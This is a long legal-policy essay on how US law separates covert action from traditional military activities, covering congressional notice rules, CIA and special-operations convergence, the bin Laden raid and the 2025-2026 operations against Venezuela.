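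The two sides resumed talks in early 1991, and the ground war against Iraq began while they were negotiating. Chesney presumes that the war made the administration more sensitive to the definition by supplying real examples of doubtful cases. The Pentagon wanted clearer protection for deception, psychological operations and "advanced force" operations. By April the leaders of the House intelligence committee expected no agreement and went ahead with a bill that did not define covert action. The Senate committee kept negotiating and reached a deal a few weeks later.

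The result appeared in June in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Authorizing Appropriations for Fiscal Year 1991 for the Intelligence Activities* (1991). The exemption kept its 1990 wording, but open hostilities now only had to be "anticipated" rather than under way or about to begin. Both houses passed the final bill on the same day, the Senate by voice vote, after what the Los Angeles Times described as months of closed negotiations.

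Because the statute didn't define "traditional military activities", the negotiators could change the term's meaning twice without changing the text, but the meaning they agreed on lacked the force of law. A lawyer could argue for ignoring the reports and giving the term its plain meaning. Chesney answers that it has no plain meaning and that the question will hardly ever reach a court. It will come up inside the executive branch and in its dealings with Congress, where officials are likely to give weight to what the two branches agreed. That prediction is probably right, but it means the exemption's limits depend on the executive's willingness to keep to them. When Bush signed the bill, he claimed discretion that extended to activities "preparatory to the execution of operations".

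### The tests in the conference report

The conference report that the U.S. House of Representatives printed on July 25, 1991 closely followed the Senate committee's explanation. It has three tests, which DeVine quotes:

1. Military personnel carry out the activity "under the direction and control of a United States military commander".
2. The activity precedes and relates to hostilities that the United States anticipates, or relates to hostilities already under way.
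3. The American role in the overall operation is "apparent or to be acknowledged publicly".

An operation that the CIA commands fails the command test even if everyone on the ground is a soldier, so the chain of command matters greatly in joint raids. A CIA operation might still not need a finding if it counts as routine support for a military one.

The acknowledgment test applies to the overall operation, so the government can hide individual steps within it. If the United States openly invades a country, it can forever deny that a team in civilian clothes cut the telephone lines the night before. This was the Pentagon's main gain over the Senate committee's first version, which would never have exempted a hidden step.

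According to Cumming, some Pentagon officials have suggested that the military should not use all of that freedom and should keep to clandestine work that the government could acknowledge if someone discovered it. The Geneva Conventions give some protection to troops whose government admits sending them, and troops on a deniable mission could lose it. Wall quotes Admiral Vern Clark, a former head of the Navy, as saying, "We have carefully tried to keep the military out of the covert world." Wall treats this as a legitimate policy concern that has no bearing on whether such missions are lawful.

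### How far "anticipated" reaches

Under the Senate committee's technical definition, hostilities are "anticipated" if the President and the Secretary of Defense (the "National Command Authorities") have approved both the secret activity and "operational planning for hostilities". In ordinary English, the word would mean that the government expects to be fighting soon.

The Pentagon constantly plans for wars that it will probably never fight. Except when a crisis forces them to hurry, planners work through contingencies that their superiors have listed in advance, for example in the Secretary's annual planning guidance. A 2006 military manual quoted by Chesney defined a contingency as "an anticipated situation" likely to involve military forces, and its examples included terrorists, subversives and natural disasters as well as foreign armies. If approved planning is all that "anticipated"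 requires, the exemption can cover almost any country where the United States might conceivably fight.

Counterterrorism further broadened the meaning of "anticipated" hostilities. In September 2001 President George W. Bush told Congress that the war on terror would not end until the United States had defeated "every terrorist group of global reach". Chesney thinks someone probably authorized planning at that time against groups that the 2001 authorization for the use of force did not cover, but he is inferring this from the speech because the plans are secret.

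In return, the administration agreed in 1991 that the President or the Secretary of Defense must approve any unacknowledged operation before hostilities begin, so a regional commander cannot order one on his own authority. Chesney calls this a milder form of the finding requirement. The Secretary is not elected, and because his job is to look after the military's interests, he may give less weight than a President would to the diplomatic damage if an operation fails. The agreement also does not require him to tell Congress.

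Once hostilities are under way, the 1991 understanding does not require even the Secretary's approval, so it matters where and when a war is going on. The fighting has to be open. When Chesney wrote in late 2011, Afghanistan clearly qualified. The drone strikes in Pakistan were doubtful, because they were widely known but the government would not officially acknowledge them. It was also unclear exactly which groups were close enough to al-Qaeda to count as the enemy, and whether hostilities in Iraq had ended.

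### Routine and other-than-routine support

The exemption also covers "routine support" for traditional military activities, whichever agency provides it. The Senate committee admitted in 1990 that deciding what is routine would "inevitably involve a subjective element", and it gave examples of routine support, such as supplying false documents, communications gear, safe houses or transport to people entering hostile territory. Chesney illustrates this with the 1980 attempt to rescue the American hostages in Iran, for which the United States tried to get people into Tehran to gather information and arrange the rescuers' movements through the city. Support can qualify even if it only helps plan an operation that never takes place.

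Support usually stops being routine when it depends on foreigners. The committee would have required a finding for secretly recruiting or training foreign nationals to take part in a possible American operation, secretly persuading foreigners to act in a certain way if the operation went ahead, or swaying public opinion in the target country while hiding the American role. The committee reasoned that the risks of such support were large enough to raise "a substantial policy issue", and that the support itself had begun to influence events abroad.

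This distinction is hard to reconcile with the 1991 deal. Suppose a special operations unit secretly trains exiles to guide an American invasion force that may never be sent. Under the committee's 1990 examples, this is other-than-routine support, which needs a finding. But if the Secretary has approved both the training and the invasion plan, the Pentagon can argue that the training is itself a traditional military activity, so the rules on support do not apply. The committee had no reason to consider this argument when it wrote its examples, because it still believed that no unacknowledged operation could be a traditional military activity.

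DeVine thinks other-than-routine support requires notice as covert action, partly because it may begin long before anyone approves planning for hostilities. That reason no longer applies once the planning is approved. He suggests that Congress consider adding the term "other-than-routine support" to the statute, which does not currently include it.

### Operational preparation of the environment

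Much secret military work before a conflict is called "operational preparation of the environment". Pentagon doctrine defines it as activities in likely or potential operational areas "to set conditions for mission execution". DeVine's examples include watching a target from close by, building up infrastructure near it and bringing forces into the area. He classes it as a traditional military activity, so it does not require notice as covert action.

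In 2009 the House intelligence committee complained, in a report that DeVine quotes, that the Pentagon applied the "preparation" label to activities with only "the slightest nexus" to some future operation that might never happen. Its main worry was that many of these activities gathered intelligence and carried the same risks as other espionage, but often escaped "the scrutiny of the intelligence committees" because the Pentagon called them preparation. The committee added that the defense committees could not be expected to oversee matters outside their jurisdiction.

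The committee was defending its own jurisdiction, and the published passage gives no examples that an outsider could check. Chesney accepts the complaint if the description is accurate, but his legal point holds either way. An operation that counts as a traditional military activity is exempt only from the covert action rules. If it also collects intelligence, a separate section of Title 50 requires the government to keep the intelligence committees informed. Chesney therefore thinks Congress could insist on these reports without passing a new law.

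### One operation under two descriptions

Suppose a hostile country is building a missile base. The President has approved planning for air strikes on it and intends to announce them when they begin. The Secretary of Defense approves a mission to weaken the base first. A dozen special operations troops, under an American military commander, will cross the border in civilian clothes and wreck the base's power supply. The government will never admit to the sabotage.

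The mission needs no finding because a military officer commands it, the President has approved planning for hostilities, the Secretary of Defense has approved the mission, and the government will acknowledge the operation as a whole.

Now suppose the President intends to let the world believe that a neighboring country carried out the air strikes. The troops, their commander and the damage they do are the same, but the sabotage is now covert action because the American role in the overall operation will stay hidden. The President has to sign a finding and normally has to notify the intelligence committees, or at least the Gang of Eight, before the troops cross the border.

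The first version is weak because the mission would still have needed no finding if the President canceled the strikes a week after the sabotage. The test is what the government intended when the mission began. The United States would then have secretly wrecked part of another country's power supply without going to war and without a finding, and outsiders could not tell whether the plan had sincerely changed or nobody had ever expected to carry it out.

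### What the military must report instead

Congress has set other reporting requirements for military operations that are exempt from the covert action rules. Most require the military to report to the defense committees after the event.

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 contains the broadest reporting requirement. The President must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, or into a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent. He must also report when forces equipped for combat enter another country, with exceptions for purposes such as training. Once a report on hostilities is due, he has 60 days to end them unless Congress authorizes them or extends the period. He can get up to 30 more days if he needs them to withdraw the troops safely.

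Presidents have found several ways around the 60-day limit, according to *Efforts to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution and the Meaning of "Hostilities"* (2026) by the Friends Committee on National Legislation, a Quaker lobbying group. They have treated repeated attacks on the same enemy as separate events, each with its own 60-day limit. They have also argued that forces already in a region were never "introduced" into hostilities there. The Obama administration argued that its air strikes in Libya were too limited, and too safe for American forces, to count as hostilities. The Trump administration also cited the lack of danger to American troops in denying that its strikes on alleged drug boats were hostilities, although it called the same strikes part of an armed conflict.

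If the strikes in Libya were not "hostilities", as the Obama administration argued, a secret operation supporting them should not qualify for the exemption for hostilities under way. Chesney notes the irony but doubts that the government has to use the same meaning for both purposes, because the administration based its argument only on past practice under the War Powers Resolution. The executive branch can therefore read "hostilities" narrowly when the word creates a duty to report and broadly when it removes one.

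Section 130f of Title 10 covers "sensitive military operations". Under the text that GovInfo published in August 2025, the Secretary of Defense must notify the defense committees in writing within 48 hours after any of the following:

- an operation to kill or capture specific people, by American forces or by a foreign partner working with them;
- an operation in self-defense or in defense of a foreign partner; or
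- an operation to free someone from hostile foreign forces.

Congress passed the first version in December 2013. It required prompt notice, with no set deadline, of killings and captures outside the United States and outside major theaters of war. Congress added the 48-hour limit in 2016. A later version excluded operations in Afghanistan, Syria and Iraq, but Congress removed that exclusion in 2021, so the duty no longer depends on location. The Secretary must also brief the committees periodically on the people and equipment assigned to these operations, including support for operations that come under the National Security Act. These briefings give the defense committees a way to learn about troops lent to the CIA.

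Section 130f would not apply to the sabotage of the missile base, since the troops are neither targeting particular people nor defending anyone. The War Powers Resolution might require a report because the troops crossed a border armed, but a few saboteurs in civilian clothes do not clearly count as forces "equipped for combat".

Two other sections require the Secretary to report spending to Congress. Section 127e, *Support of special operations to combat terrorism*, lets the Secretary spend up to $100 million a year (the limit in the U.S. Code as of September 2026) on foreign forces, irregular groups or individuals who help American special operations forces fight terrorism. The senior American diplomat in the country has to agree, and the Secretary cannot delegate the decision. He must normally notify the defense committees in writing at least 15 days before the support begins, and again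 before changing its funding by $1 million or 20 percent, whichever is less. In extraordinary circumstances he may notify them up to 48 hours afterwards.

The notice must describe the recipients, the operation's execute orders and the enemies the recipients are fighting, and must state whether Congress has authorized force against each enemy. In one respect this is stricter than a finding, which need only disclose whether the President expects outsiders to participate significantly. Section 127e does not itself authorize covert action or sending American troops into hostilities. A related provision of the U.S. Code, *Support of Special Operations for Irregular Warfare*, allows another $20 million a year for foreigners who help special operations forces in work that does not involve armed conflict.

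Section 127f pays for preparation of the environment. Congress enacted it in January 2021 and wrote the Pentagon's definition of the term into it. In July 2023, DeVine gave the yearly limit as $15 million. As of September 2026, the U.S. Code's *Expenditure of funds for clandestine activities that support operational preparation* sets the limit at $40 million, which also covers networks for recovering Americans stranded in hostile territory. The Secretary must personally approve any expenditure above $250,000. He can certify an amount without specifying what it bought, and the government's accountants have to accept his certificate, an arrangement that resembles the CIA's unvouchered money.

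The defense committees now receive a quarterly briefing and an annual report on preparation paid for by the fund, which answers part of the 2009 complaint. Congress also barred the Pentagon from using section 127f to authorize intelligence work. But the section does not provide for notice to the intelligence committees, and officials still have to decide whether a team watching a target is preparing for an operation or collecting intelligence. The section also doesn't settle the argument about foreigners, because in "limited and special circumstances" the money can pay irregular forces or individuals to prepare for operations.

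| Operation or activity | Who approves | Who is told | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert action | The President, in a finding | The intelligence committees or the Gang of Eight | Normally before it starts |
| Unacknowledged military operation before anticipated hostilities | The President or the Secretary of Defense | Nobody, unless another rule applies | No set time |
| Unacknowledged military operation during open hostilities | Whoever the execute order requires | Nobody, unless another rule applies | No set time |
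| Sending forces into hostilities (War Powers Resolution) | The President | Congress as a whole | Within 48 hours after |
| Sensitive military operation (130f) | The section names no one | The defense committees | Within 48 hours after |
| Support to foreign forces against terrorism (127e) | The Secretary, with the senior US diplomat's agreement | The defense committees | 15 days before, or within 48 hours after in extraordinary circumstances |
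| Clandestine preparation (127f) | The Secretary, who may delegate sums up to $250,000 | The defense committees | Quarterly and yearly, after |

The defense committees also receive monthly briefings on counterterrorism operations. The Defense Clandestine Service, the Pentagon's own spy service, must report quarterly to both the defense and the intelligence committees, so Congress can evidently require that the same report go to both.

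### The attempt of 2003

In 2003 the Senate intelligence committee tried to recover some of what it had conceded in 1991. Special operations forces were taking a larger part in the war on terrorism, and the committee quietly sought to oversee some of their secret missions. The Washington Times revealed the plan that August, reporting that it would require a presidential finding. According to Chesney, the proposal would have covered unacknowledged military activity outside any country where the United States had an open combat presence. It would have applied to a secret raid in a country at peace, for example, but not to one in Afghanistan.

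This test was easier to apply than the one from 1991. Officials can usually tell whether American troops are openly fighting in a country, but whether hostilities are "anticipated" depends on secret plans. The proposal failed. The Pentagon fought it fiercely, as did the Armed Services committees of both houses, which would have had to share their oversight of the military with the intelligence committees.

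### Wall and Chesney on where to draw the line

Wall would decide these cases by looking at the chain of command. He argues that if troops act under military command and control on an execute order from the Secretary of Defense, the operation is military and not an intelligence activity. He calls attempts by congressional overseers to reclassify military preparation as intelligence "legally and historically unsupportable". He thinks much of the dispute is about jurisdiction and money, and that the real problem is an outdated division of work among the committees, which discourages soldiers and intelligence officers from cooperating when they most need to.

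His rule is clear, because a commander can tell at once whether he has an execute order but may not know what the President intends to acknowledge. But it is an incomplete reading of the 1991 understanding, because military command is only one of the three tests. Section 3093 binds every department, and DeVine notes that if the Pentagon carried out a covert action, it would do so under a military chain of command. In the second version of the missile base story, the troops have a military commander and could have an execute order from the Secretary, but the President still has to sign a finding.

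Chesney starts from the risk that a country will retaliate if it discovers that the United States has secretly used force on its territory. That country will hardly care whether the CIA or the military was responsible. He accepts looser rules inside a combat zone, where the United States is already fighting openly. Elsewhere he would require the President or the Secretary of Defense to approve at least every use of lethal force, and preferably every unacknowledged military operation.

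Chesney models his proposal on the practice of Robert Gates, who said that as Secretary of Defense he had changed all the execute orders to have commanders seek presidential approval before using force. Gates discussed types of missions with the President in advance, and the President could then delegate authority to strike, so commanders did not have to call the White House each time a target appeared. Chesney concedes that approval is worth less the more broadly it is given, a weakness it shares with broadly worded findings.

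Chesney would also revive the 2003 notice requirement but send the notices to the Armed Services committees, which would remove those committees' main reason for opposing it. For the most sensitive operations, the President could notify a small group modeled on the Gang of Eight. He would add the chief majority and minority lawyers of the committees concerned to advise the members, making a "Gang of Twelve".

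Chesney has the better case on what the law should require, and Congress has moved partway toward his position since he wrote in 2012. Section 130f requires prompt notice to the defense committees of operations to kill or capture particular people. It does not specify who must approve them, and it does not cover most sabotage, deception and propaganda. When those activities come before any open fighting, the main safeguard is still approval by the President or the Secretary, which Congress described in committee reports but never wrote into section 3093. When Congress legislated on the exemption in 2018, it declared that clandestine military operations in cyberspace are traditional military activities.

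## Raids and strikes shared by special operations forces and the CIA

Whether a secret raid needs a finding depends largely on who commands it. Since 1980 the CIA has acquired armed aircraft, and special operations forces have acquired their own spies. A President who wants someone captured or killed abroad can therefore often choose which to put in charge. Chesney calls this trend "convergence" and argues that it has made the old legal categories harder to apply.

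### The failed Iran rescue and the Army's own spies

In 1980 President Carter sent Delta Force troops to rescue the hostages in Tehran. The troops needed tactical intelligence and secret logistical help inside Iran, but the CIA could not provide enough of either. The Iranians had captured some of its officers and files when they seized the US embassy, and the agency had problems with staffing and morale. The mission ended in a deadly accident at a staging area inside Iran. Afterwards the special operations community concluded that no government organization could have given the rescuers the support they needed.

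For a second attempt to rescue the hostages in Iran, the Joint Chiefs of Staff created a temporary unit to gather intelligence and support the strike force. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, before the unit could do this. Within two weeks General Edward Meyer, the Army's chief of staff, authorized a permanent version called the Intelligence Support Activity.

The new unit reportedly became involved in a private scheme to rescue American prisoners of war supposedly still in Laos. The Pentagon's inspector general found that it lacked proper oversight of its missions and spending. In May 1982, Frank Carlucci, the deputy secretary of defense and formerly the CIA's second-ranking official, wrote, "We seem to have created our own CIA." He ordered the unit to stop work within 30 days unless someone devised a more accountable structure for it.

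The unit survived under a 1983 charter that Chesney describes. It needed approval from both the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency to collect intelligence, and it had to comply with Executive Order 12333 for covert action. The Army's general counsel had to make sure that every congressional committee overseeing the unit's work or budget stayed informed.

### The CIA's move toward lethal force

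During the same years, the CIA was moving toward work the military had usually done. In November 1984, President Reagan apparently approved a plan to train Lebanese units to strike terrorists before they could attack Americans. Stanley Sporkin, the agency's general counsel, had advised that killing in national self-defense, unlike the plots against Castro, was not assassination. The plan collapsed after American special operations troops twice inspected the Lebanese recruits and judged them unfit.

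President Clinton's lawyers used much the same argument about Osama bin Laden in 1998, but his instructions to the CIA were inconsistent. A December 1998 memorandum let one group of Afghan allies kill bin Laden if capturing him seemed impossible. Later memoranda for other allied forces were vaguer or stricter. In early 2000 Ahmed Shah Massoud, an Afghan commander working with the CIA, sent men with rockets to bombard a camp where bin Laden might have been. The CIA's lawyers feared the agency had no authority to take part in a purely lethal attack, and the CIA told Massoud to call it off. He could not reach his men in time, but their rockets had no discernible effect. Throughout this period, Clinton was willing to have the military kill bin Laden with cruise missiles.

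Armed drones let the CIA kill without help from foreign allies. Before September 11, 2001, its director, George Tenet, doubted that he should operate them at all and asked, "Who takes the shot?" Two senior colleagues said they would happily pull the trigger, but he told them they had no authority to do so. President Bush's memorandum of September 17, 2001, which authorized the CIA's detention program, also let the agency kill al-Qaeda militants around the world, according to press reports that Chesney cites. Tenet had asked for broad terms so that he would not have to return to the President for each operation.

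The CIA's first reported drone strike, in Yemen in November 2002, killed a man suspected of planning the attack on the destroyer USS *Cole* and the five others in his car, one of them an American citizen. Unnamed officials defended the strike by saying that Yemen had consented and that the dead men were combatants under the laws of war. The CIA and the military were thus using the same weapon and legal justification against the same enemy.

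In Pakistan, the CIA made only a few strikes a year from 2004 until mid-2008. Bush then stopped seeking Pakistan's permission because intelligence suggested that Pakistani officials were sometimes warning the targets. The New America Foundation, a research institute, counted 53 strikes in 2009 and 118 in 2010.

### The al-Qaeda order

JSOC received comparable authority two or three years after the CIA. Dana Priest and William Arkin of the *Washington Post* dated its execute order against al-Qaeda to September 2003. Eric Schmitt and Mark Mazzetti of the *New York Times* dated what seems to be the same order to the spring of 2004. Priest and Arkin counted 15 countries in the order. The *Times* reporters gave a range of 15 to 20, so they may have been describing a later version.

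The order set out in advance what JSOC could do in each country and who had to approve it. In Iraq and Afghanistan, JSOC could kill al-Qaeda targets without asking anyone higher in the chain of command. In Somalia it needed the Secretary of Defense's approval, and in Pakistan or Syria it needed the President's. The Pentagon had previously sought approval case by case, which could take days when it had only hours to act.

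The order also covered intelligence gathering and psychological operations to confuse or trap al-Qaeda members. Priest and Arkin reported that JSOC traced terrorist money through international banks and sent small teams in civilian clothes to US embassies to help with "media and messaging campaigns". The CIA had traditionally done this kind of work, and some of it would require a finding if the CIA did it.

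### Mixed teams and borrowed crews

The two organizations also worked together so closely that visiting officials in Afghanistan could not tell their people apart. Greg Miller and Julie Tate of the *Washington Post*, whom Chesney cites, described joint "omega" or "cross matrix" teams in Afghanistan, Iraq and Yemen. Team members wore civilian clothes and drove Toyota pickup trucks. The teams were meant to develop sources and, if necessary, lead the way for a larger lethal force. They entered Pakistan several times.

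Either the military or the CIA could command a shared operation. In October 2008, military commanders supported a CIA-directed raid in Syria. In September 2011, military and CIA drones, all operating under the CIA's authority, took part in the strike in Yemen that killed Anwar al-Awlaki, an American-born member of al-Qaeda.

In Pakistan the CIA commanded a fleet of 30 drones, but Air Force personnel flew them from a base in the United States. The strikes were still not traditional military activities, because the crews were not under a military commander.

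### The 9/11 Commission's proposal

The 9/11 Commission thought the duplication was wasteful. In 2004 it recommended that the Defense Department take over "lead responsibility for directing and executing paramilitary operations, whether clandestine or covert". Special Operations Command would have absorbed the CIA's capacity for such work.

Neither the Pentagon nor the CIA wanted the change. At a commission hearing, Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld and his deputy, Paul Wolfowitz, suggested that the two did not have identical capabilities. General Richard Myers, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said the teamwork was already "pretty darn good". Both organizations later advised Bush to reject the proposal, and it was not adopted.

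The proposal would have settled who commands paramilitary operations, but JSOC would still have needed a finding for any covert action it took over from the CIA.

### The bin Laden raid

The May 2011 raid in Abbottabad, Pakistan, was the first full public test of these arrangements. Leon Panetta called it a "title 50" operation in an interview and said that he commanded the mission as CIA director. He added that "the real commander was Admiral McRaven", the head of JSOC, who was in charge of the military operation on the ground.

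Using CIA authority did not lower the level of approval required, because under the al-Qaeda order JSOC would also have needed the President's consent to kill someone in Pakistan. One possible reason for using it is the disputed belief that only the CIA could act without a host country's permission. Another is that covert status let the United States deny involvement if the mission went wrong. Berger (2012), an Army lieutenant colonel writing at the National War College, calls this an "insurance policy" and doubts that it was worth much, because Obama would announce a successful raid and wreckage or prisoners would reveal American involvement in a badly failed one. Deniability would have helped only if the team had turned back early, for example because Pakistan had detected the helicopters.

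The September 2001 memorandum already let the CIA kill al-Qaeda's leaders, so the raid may not have required a new finding. The raid probably counted as a "significant undertaking" because it endangered lives, and such undertakings require written notice to Congress. Berger focuses on command and does not report which members of Congress heard about the raid beforehand.

Berger accepts that the raid was legal under American law but objects to how the administration organized it. His first objection concerns command, which in military law is a power that only the President, the Secretary of Defense and military officers hold. A President can put troops under the CIA director's control, but the director cannot give them an order that binds them under military law. Berger also thinks a President cannot give another official the duties that the Senate confirms a Secretary of Defense to perform.

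Berger also worries about captured soldiers. A soldier who fights lawfully in a war has combatant immunity, so the enemy may hold him as a prisoner of war but may not prosecute him for killing. Spies lack this immunity. Berger ties it to membership in an army under responsible military command, and fears that replacing the Secretary of Defense with the CIA director in the chain of command would destroy it. If Pakistan had captured the SEALs, the United States would have demanded prisoner-of-war treatment for them, and Pakistan could have answered that they had been working for an intelligence agency.

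Panetta's account of McRaven's role partly answers Berger's objection about command. The SEALs took their orders from an admiral, and the CIA director stood between that admiral and the President. Section 3093 also provides for employees of other departments to take part in covert action under written rules, so Congress must have foreseen some arrangement of this kind. Berger's objection is stronger against Panetta's word "commands" than against what apparently happened.

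The reply on captured soldiers is more complicated. Berger explains that members of a country's regular forces qualify for prisoner-of-war status automatically, while the conditions about commanders and insignia apply to fighters outside the army. A SEAL on loan to the CIA is still in the Navy. Pakistan was not at war with the United States, so its courts might have treated armed intruders as criminals whichever agency had sent them. The greater danger to the SEALs was that the United States might have denied sending them, in which case it could hardly have claimed them as its soldiers.

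That danger comes from deniability and would remain if the Pentagon ran the covert action. It weakens the case for one of the two arrangements Berger proposes, a covert action under the normal military chain of command. He prefers to treat such raids as traditional military activities, with the Secretary of Defense in charge. He cites the rescue of an American citizen in Somalia in early 2012, which the military carried out secretly and Obama then reported to Congress in a letter consistent with the War Powers Resolution. Berger would also revive the 9/11 Commission's proposal.

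### Venezuela: the boat strikes

Within four months, President Trump used both the military and the CIA against targets connected with Venezuela's government. On September 2, 2025, the military began destroying boats that the administration said were smuggling drugs. The first strike killed 11 people, whom the administration described as members of the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua, according to Brookings. By mid-October, the military had destroyed at least five boats and killed 27 people, according to WBHM's *Trump confirms the CIA is conducting covert operations inside Venezuela*.

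Trump reported the strikes to Congress under the War Powers Resolution. According to Bridgeman, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) in *Key Questions on U.S. Killing Tren de Aragua Leader Inside Venezuela*, he relied on his constitutional powers as commander in chief and chief executive. In October the administration reportedly told Congress that the United States was in a "non-international armed conflict" with drug cartels. This is the legal term for a war between a government and an organized armed group.

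The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel also wrote a classified opinion that apparently approved the strikes. Executive Functions' *The Venezuela Boat Strikes and the Justice Department’s Golden Shield* explains that such an opinion in effect protects officials from later prosecution if they rely on it.

Trump publicized the strikes, but many members of Congress could not learn the legal reasoning behind them. On October 23 the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, Himes and Warner (2025), wrote to the Director of National Intelligence that no executive agency had told them about its legal analysis. They asked whether intelligence agency lawyers had independently reviewed the strikes, since intelligence staff might be helping the military carry them out. Six days later the administration excluded Democrats from a secret briefing on the campaign. Warner called this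 "corrosive to our democracy" (Barnes, Jimison and Mineiro, 2025, *Democrats Condemn Trump Administration for Secrecy on Boat Strikes*).

### Venezuela: the CIA finding and the dock strike

On October 15, 2025, the *New York Times* reported that Trump had authorized the CIA to act in Venezuela, and he confirmed it the same day. He said he did so because Venezuela had "emptied their prisons" into the United States and because drugs were coming from there, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Confirms Report He Authorized CIA Action in Venezuela* (2025).

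Trump did not describe what he had approved. The Nightly's *Donald Trump boat attacks* reported that the authority covered lethal operations in Venezuela and a range of activities in the Caribbean, and that the CIA could act against President Nicolás Maduro or his government alone or alongside a larger military operation. The finding was therefore apparently written for a campaign in which the CIA and the military might take over each other's roles.

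It remains unclear when Trump signed the finding and whether he reported it to the full intelligence committees or only to the Gang of Eight. Just Security's *Will the Intelligence Committees Meet the Challenge of CIA Covert Action* questioned his stated rationale because only a small share of the cocaine and almost none of the fentanyl entering the United States passes through Venezuela. Committee members could test that rationale against the objectives in the finding.

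In December a drone strike destroyed a port facility in Venezuela. An Associated Press report carried by Michigan Public (2025) attributed the attack to the CIA and described it as apparently the first American strike on land in the campaign. The October finding presumably authorized it. Like the bin Laden raid, the strike probably counted as a significant undertaking, but it is not publicly known whether Trump gave written notice of it, or to whom.

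The Associated Press suggested that Trump may have expected less scrutiny from lawmakers if the CIA carried out the strike. That suggestion has a legal basis, although there is no direct evidence of his motive. The War Powers Resolution applies to the armed forces, so a strike by CIA personnel would arguably not require a report to the full Congress or start the 60-day limit. That argument would be harder to make if Air Force crews flew the drone, as they did in Pakistan, but it is unclear who flew this one.

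### Venezuela: the capture of Maduro

On December 23, 2025, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel completed a memorandum on a plan to seize Maduro, who faced American criminal charges. The memorandum relied on facts that officials had presented to the office's lawyers the day before, according to KION. The department released a redacted version on January 13, 2026, ten days after the raid.

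The memorandum treated the raid as law enforcement with military support. According to Lawfare, the lawyers argued that the President has inherent constitutional power to order arrests abroad, and that the operation did not amount to "war in a constitutional sense", which would have required Congress's approval. They reached this view even though they expected resistance from as many as 75 anti-aircraft sites and acknowledged that using ground troops usually weighs in favor of asking Congress.

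Just Security's *The Trump Administration’s Theory of Constitutional War Powers* criticizes the memorandum for leaving the decisive judgments to Trump. The memorandum says the President "likely could conclude" that the operation fell short of war, but does not reach that conclusion itself. It also concedes that the intelligence on Maduro's ties to the supposed conflict with the cartels was "somewhat contradictory", and that commanders had not described him as a direct or imminent threat to American forces. These concessions weaken any claim of self-defense, the usual justification for using force in another country without its consent.

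American forces bombed targets across Venezuela on January 3, 2026, seized Nicolás Maduro and his wife, Cilia Flores, and took them to New York for trial. Members of Congress criticized the lack of prior notice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Capture of Venezuela’s Nicolás Maduro* (2026). Even Republican leaders said nobody had told them in advance, according to Newsday. On January 8 the Senate voted to advance a resolution that would have required Trump to withdraw American forces from unauthorized hostilities in Venezuela. The following week Senate Republicans, under pressure from Trump, voted to dismiss it.

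The government intended to acknowledge the raid, so it was not covert action. Trump therefore did not have to send the intelligence committees a finding or explain why he had not told them beforehand.

In September 2026, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said the agency's intelligence, including information from cyber operations, had helped special forces find Maduro and seize him within four minutes of landing (Matishak, 2026, *CIA official touts agency’s Cyber Mission Center in capture of Venezuela’s Maduro*). That help could have counted as intelligence collection or as routine support for a military operation, neither of which needs a finding. If the agency also bribed guards or spread false information, it may have used the October finding, but no official has said so.

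### Venezuela: the killing of a gang leader

On June 12, 2026, Trump announced that Southern Command, the military headquarters for most of Latin America, had killed the Tren de Aragua leader known as Niño Guerrero inside Venezuela. He said the strike took place "at my direction", according to Common Dreams' *'More Lawless, Performative Killing'* (2026). It was reportedly the first US missile strike to kill a gang leader in Latin America, according to the Atlantic Council's *The recent US-Venezuelan strike on Tren de Aragua’s leader will reverberate*. Venezuela's interim government, which had replaced Maduro's, said it had cooperated.

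Bridgeman and colleagues ask what legal authority covered the killing. They argue that if the United States was not in an armed conflict with the gang, the military could not kill Guerrero simply because he belonged to it. Venezuela's consent would not make the killing lawful, they say, because a country can authorize others to do only what it could lawfully do itself. They also doubt that Venezuela consented freely, because the United States had seized its previous president five months earlier.

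They assume that the CIA was involved, though the extent of its role is unclear. They ask whether the agency's lawyers considered the ban on assassination in Executive Order 12333, whether Trump reported the strike to Congress within 48 hours, and whether members had been briefed beforehand. Section 130f of Title 10 appears to have also required notice to the defense committees within 48 hours. If the CIA had commanded the strike, the law would have required notice to the intelligence committees, normally in advance.

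### Whether an announced action is still covert

The BBC's *How CIA deployment gives Trump no 'limitations' on Venezuela action* called Trump's confirmation of the CIA finding a "highly unusual admission". The confirmation did not necessarily change the legal status of the CIA's later operations, because the definition of covert action applies to particular activities and Trump had acknowledged only the program. If, after October 15, the CIA secretly paid a Venezuelan officer to desert, it presumably still meant to conceal that payment.

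An explosion at a port is different, because everyone had reason to suspect the United States once the President had announced that the CIA was at work there. The safer reading is that officials who refuse to confirm a particular strike still intend to hide the American role in it, even if few people are fooled. A lawyer could argue that officials can't have intended to keep the American role from being apparent after such an announcement, so the strike did not need a finding. But that argument would perversely let a President avoid the finding rules by publicizing the CIA's work.

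Assuming Berger is right, Obama intended to announce the bin Laden raid if it succeeded and deny it if it was aborted. The Senate Intelligence Committee's 1991 test is based on the government's intent at the outset, and it does not settle how to classify an operation when that intent depends on the result. Treating the raid as covert action was the more cautious choice because it triggered the rules on presidential approval and notice.

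If an announced operation is not covert action, the CIA needs another legal basis for it, which the disputed "third way" reading of the 1947 act would provide. Kenneth Anderson, a law professor whom Chesney cites, wanted the law to recognize merely "deniable" operations as a separate category. He argued in 2011 that refusing to discuss drone strikes that everyone knew about damaged the government's legitimacy.

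Publicity can also add to the pressure on a foreign government. In December 2026 the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, said that the people who planned and carried out the Venezuelan operation were now working on Cuba, and he urged Cuba's leaders to avoid Maduro's fate, according to ABC Color's *Director de la CIA dice que los autores de operación contra Maduro* (2026). An open threat like this is not covert action, even if the people he mentioned are also working in secret.

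### Choosing the rule or combining the skills

Critics of blended operations argue that officials can choose whichever set of rules is weaker for a given task. Their best evidence comes from Venezuela. The military sank the boats, so the intelligence committees had no right to a finding. The CIA reportedly struck the dock, which may have kept the attack outside the War Powers Resolution. The military seized Maduro, and congressional leaders heard nothing beforehand. Officials may have had good operational reasons for each choice, but each also removed a form of notice that the other choice would have required.

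Mixed staffing also complicates oversight. Himes and Warner could ask about intelligence employees who helped with the boat strikes, but their committees did not oversee the military operation itself. Similarly, the defense committees could ask about soldiers on loan to the CIA but did not oversee the CIA operations those soldiers supported.

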